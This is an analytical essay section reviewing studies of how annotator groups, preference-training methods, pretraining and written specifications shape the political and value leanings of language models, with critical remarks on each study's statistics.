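*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares the profiles of 23 frontier models with people's ideal weights for five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Politics made little difference to people's ideal weights. Only the weight for equity varied meaningfully, falling by 0.012 with each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale, or about 0.05 across the whole scale. GPT-5's profile gave safety 0.39 and autonomy zero, while an even split would give each value 0.20. A model's profile can therefore be much further from an even split than progressives and conservatives are from each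 other.

The paper also concludes that the models serve the political centre worst. But it describes the shortfall as U-shaped across the political scale, which would ordinarily mean that the models serve the two extremes worst, so this conclusion needs checking.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four small open models with the annotators of four datasets, including *Annotators with Attitudes* and the cancelling corpus. All four models diverged from annotators in sub-Saharan Africa. This is plausible, since annotators from that region in D3CODE agreed with one another, relative to outsiders, more than annotators from any other region did. But the method reduces each annotator to three numbers, the quartiles of a score for how badly that person's labels fitted the model's predictions, so two people who disagreed about every post could have the same quartiles.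 Lai and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text caused the divergence, but they did not test this.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests reward models, which brings the comparison one step closer to human feedback. The models consistently favoured some groups' opinions on the Pew questions, and the ranking of groups correlated at 0.67 across models. One might expect the ranking to vary more between models if each developer's own annotators had determined it. A shared cause seems likelier, such as similar pretraining text or reuse of the same preference data.

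Some tasks may have no group differences for a model to learn. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters chose between actions that displayed different psychological traits. Their choices were consistent across the recorded nationality, age and gender groups, although most raters lived in the US or the UK.

### Training on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from one group at a time. An uncensored model first wrote 1,761 responses to questions about gender, some under instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The researchers then recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and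 three other qualities.

The ratings differed somewhat between groups, even with a random intercept for each participant. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. Likewise, if half of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would, and if half of liberals agreed, about 56% of conservatives would.

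The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of two groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present or absent. In separate experiments, the researchers kept the mix of raters the same and changed how they collected, combined or used the ratings.

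| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback and men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's |
| White participants' feedback and Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white participants' |
| Liberals' feedback and conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' |
| Five-point ratings and yes/no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 lower with five points |
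| Every rating kept and majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower with every rating |
| DPO and GRPO, another training method | Toxicity | 0.139 lower with DPO |
| Every rating kept and unanimous items only | Toxicity | 0.203 lower with every rating |

Changing the annotator group changed the models by a few percentage points, about as much as changing the rating scale did and less than changing the treatment of disagreement did.

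The group effects are less certain than their p-values (0.010 or lower) suggest. All seven models learned from the same people, so their results don't show what another sample of liberals or Black participants would have produced. Only 138 participants were Black and 208 were conservative. At five ratings each, the Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching set from white participants could not be larger.

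The groups also rated different responses. Each person rated five randomly chosen responses, so 690 ratings would cover only about a third of the 1,761 responses. Roughly two thirds of the responses in one group's training set would be missing from the other's, so some of the difference between the models could come from which responses each group saw. Training pairs of models on random halves of the participants, the check proposed for Delphi, would show how often chance alone produces a gap of 0.046.

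Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. DPO learns from which of two answers has the higher rating, so adding a point to all of a group's ratings would produce the same model. The groups must therefore have differed in which responses they preferred, how consistently they rated them, or what they happened to see.

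This pattern could also come from the scorer, GPT-4o-mini. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to white liberals', models trained on their feedback will score well. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the scores 85% of the time, but the researchers did not ask members of each group to rate the finished models. Conservatives might have preferred the model trained on conservatives' feedback. The study is therefore poor evidence about whose feedback makes a better model, though it is fair evidence that changing the raters changes the model.

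The amount of data each method kept can't fully explain the large effects of handling disagreement. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous items would leave perhaps 260, and a model trained on so little data would change little. Majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than picking one person's rating at random (0.146). With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Averaging also left one label per response, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). So how strongly people felt seems to carry useful information.

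### Mixing two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoided the problem of different texts by keeping the questions the same and changing only the answers. They chose Pew questions on which most members of one group gave a different answer from most members of another, which left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They rewrote some of the questions 25 ways each for training and held back the rest. Then they built 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

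Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned from these sets. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO has the model produce several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. The researchers measured which side a model took by

$$A(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2},$$

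where $p$ is the first group's share of the training answers, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gave the first or the second group's majority answer. If $A(0.7)$ is 0.85, a 70% majority in the data has become an 85% majority in the answers.

All five training sequences amplified the imbalance in this way on questions covered in training. The models' answers to the held-back questions also shifted towards the larger group, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Most of this shift happened as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and it then levelled off.

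The amplification pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used a model's full probabilities instead of counting only its most likely answer, as Delphi's demo did. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although a group's share of the data still affected the results. Many current models reason first, so the results from direct answers may overstate the problem for them.

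Liu and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that the balance of opinions in training data can determine the balance of opinions in a model. But the test was artificially strong, because each group gave only one answer to each question and the researchers dropped every question on which the two majorities agreed. The opinions of real groups overlap. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other choose a given answer, as with a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, a pool with three times as many people from the first group would give that answer 53% of the time. Even a pool drawn entirely from the first group would give it only 56% of the time. Real pools would therefore mostly produce mixtures near the middle of the range Liu and colleagues tested, though amplification could still enlarge such a small lean.

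A model's existing political lean can also be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers brought even strongly partisan models back to the middle. DPO on balanced answers barely moved them, so correcting them required data with a clear majority from the other party. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no data mixture restored balance. A developer who recruits a balanced annotator pool late in training may therefore see little effect if the model already leans one way.

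### Who supplies preference data

InstructGPT's annotators are the best-documented early group. Long Ouyang and others (2022) hired about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a demographic survey. Of those 19, about half were Southeast Asian, a third were white, and fewer than one in five were American. Three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree. They resembled the Norm Bank's annotators in age and education but hardly at all in nationality or race.

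That makes it hard to attribute the resemblance between OpenAI's feedback-trained models and liberal Americans to the contractors' own politics. Filipino and Bangladeshi graduates may share some liberal American opinions, but the contractors also followed OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI selected them partly for agreement with its researchers. The resemblance is at least as likely to come from the people who wrote the instructions.

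Later research datasets have recruited far more widely. Hannah Rose Kirk and others (2024) built PRISM from the conversations of 1,500 people in 75 countries, and published each person's traits alongside their ratings. Lily Hong Zhang and others (2025) released Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

The Meta team's work also shows the limits of recruitment. According to Ali and colleagues, the team surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and found that 21 leading models gave much less varied answers than people did. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had already warned that standard training may narrow the range of views a model expresses. If both answers in a pair take the same view, a conservative and a liberal can only choose the better-written one, so the data won't show how their values differ.

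Commercial developers usually reveal much less about their annotator pools. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose, instruct and check annotators. So in 2026, outsiders can't compare most commercial models with a published description of their annotators, the way Fraser and colleagues did with Delphi.

### The training stage that sets a model's values

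Preference data comes late in training, after a model has learned from a huge body of text and then from example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each later stage changes a model's expressed values. At many points during training, they asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

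Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the answers of Llama and Qwen models trained on either WildChat, which contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a language model. With WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 for a small Llama model, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each model moved towards the mix of stances in its data. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts were a side effect.

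The next stage, training on two popular preference datasets, changed much less on most topics. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13. That description fits climate change less well, because one of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than Alpaca had done for immigration.

The effect is generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets seldom take different stances and differ mostly in length, tone and style. When the researchers built pairs with one supportive and one opposing answer, DPO raised support for immigration by up to 0.53, while PPO, the usual method in RLHF, barely changed it. PPO penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts.

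Annotators' values can therefore matter a lot on the few pairs that involve values, but not on the rest. Suppose 5% of pairs involve a conflict between values, and two groups' choices on those pairs differ by 12 percentage points. Replacing one group with the other would then change about six labels in every thousand. The other 95% wouldn't push the model the opposite way, so a sensitive training method could still pick up the difference, though a method that keeps the model close to its starting point probably wouldn't.

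Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models when it applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on tests of refusals, harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models. Its tests also concern safety, and two models that refuse the same dangerous requests could still answer questions about loyalty or religion differently.

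Pretraining also affects the values of reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it ranked every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

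One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama ranked forms of "Freedom" highest. The annotators were the same, so they can't explain the difference. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

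On positively worded questions, the Llama group ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma group did, and words for care, loyalty and purity lower. This doesn't match the usual division between liberals and conservatives, so guessing the annotators' politics from these rankings would be misleading. However, one-word answers differ greatly from advice in a real conversation, where the base model's influence may be weaker.

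### Written specifications and feedback from models

Developers have also replaced some annotators with written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to follow a list of principles. A model then picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and these choices train the reward model in place of people's judgements about harm. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and risks enforcing a narrow set of values. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents on how their models should behave.

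Such documents can matter even where people still do the labelling. Developers who check annotators' answers against their own are using the annotators in the role Coyne calls extension. The more closely the annotators match the developers' answers, the less the annotators' backgrounds can affect the data.

The make-up of the pool still matters. The handful of employees who write a specification can be less representative than a crowd of annotators. Their choices also have a wider effect than an annotator's label, which affects one comparison, because a single sentence in a specification can affect millions.

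Having a small number of principles makes it practical to ask the public about them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. With a random sample of that size, the estimated share who support a principle has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Getting the same precision for every item in a large preference dataset would take hundreds of millions of labels.

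The people a model learned from also shape the feedback it gives. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on answers from teacher models with a known political lean. The students acquired the teachers' lean even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Removing political topics from such data would therefore not be enough to remove the lean.

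WildChat is a real example of this inheritance. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained partly on human feedback, and training on them made Bhatia and colleagues' models markedly more neutral. If another developer trains a model on WildChat today, some of the model's neutrality may come from OpenAI's contractors or the staff who instructed them. A description of that developer's own annotators would not include either group.

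A model's own outlook can also affect how it applies a written principle. If the principle is to prefer the more caring answer, the label depends on what the model counts as caring. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that judges built on Gemma and Llama could apply the same principle differently because of what they learned in pretraining. Researchers could measure this by having several models and a varied sample of people label the same pairs under the same principle.
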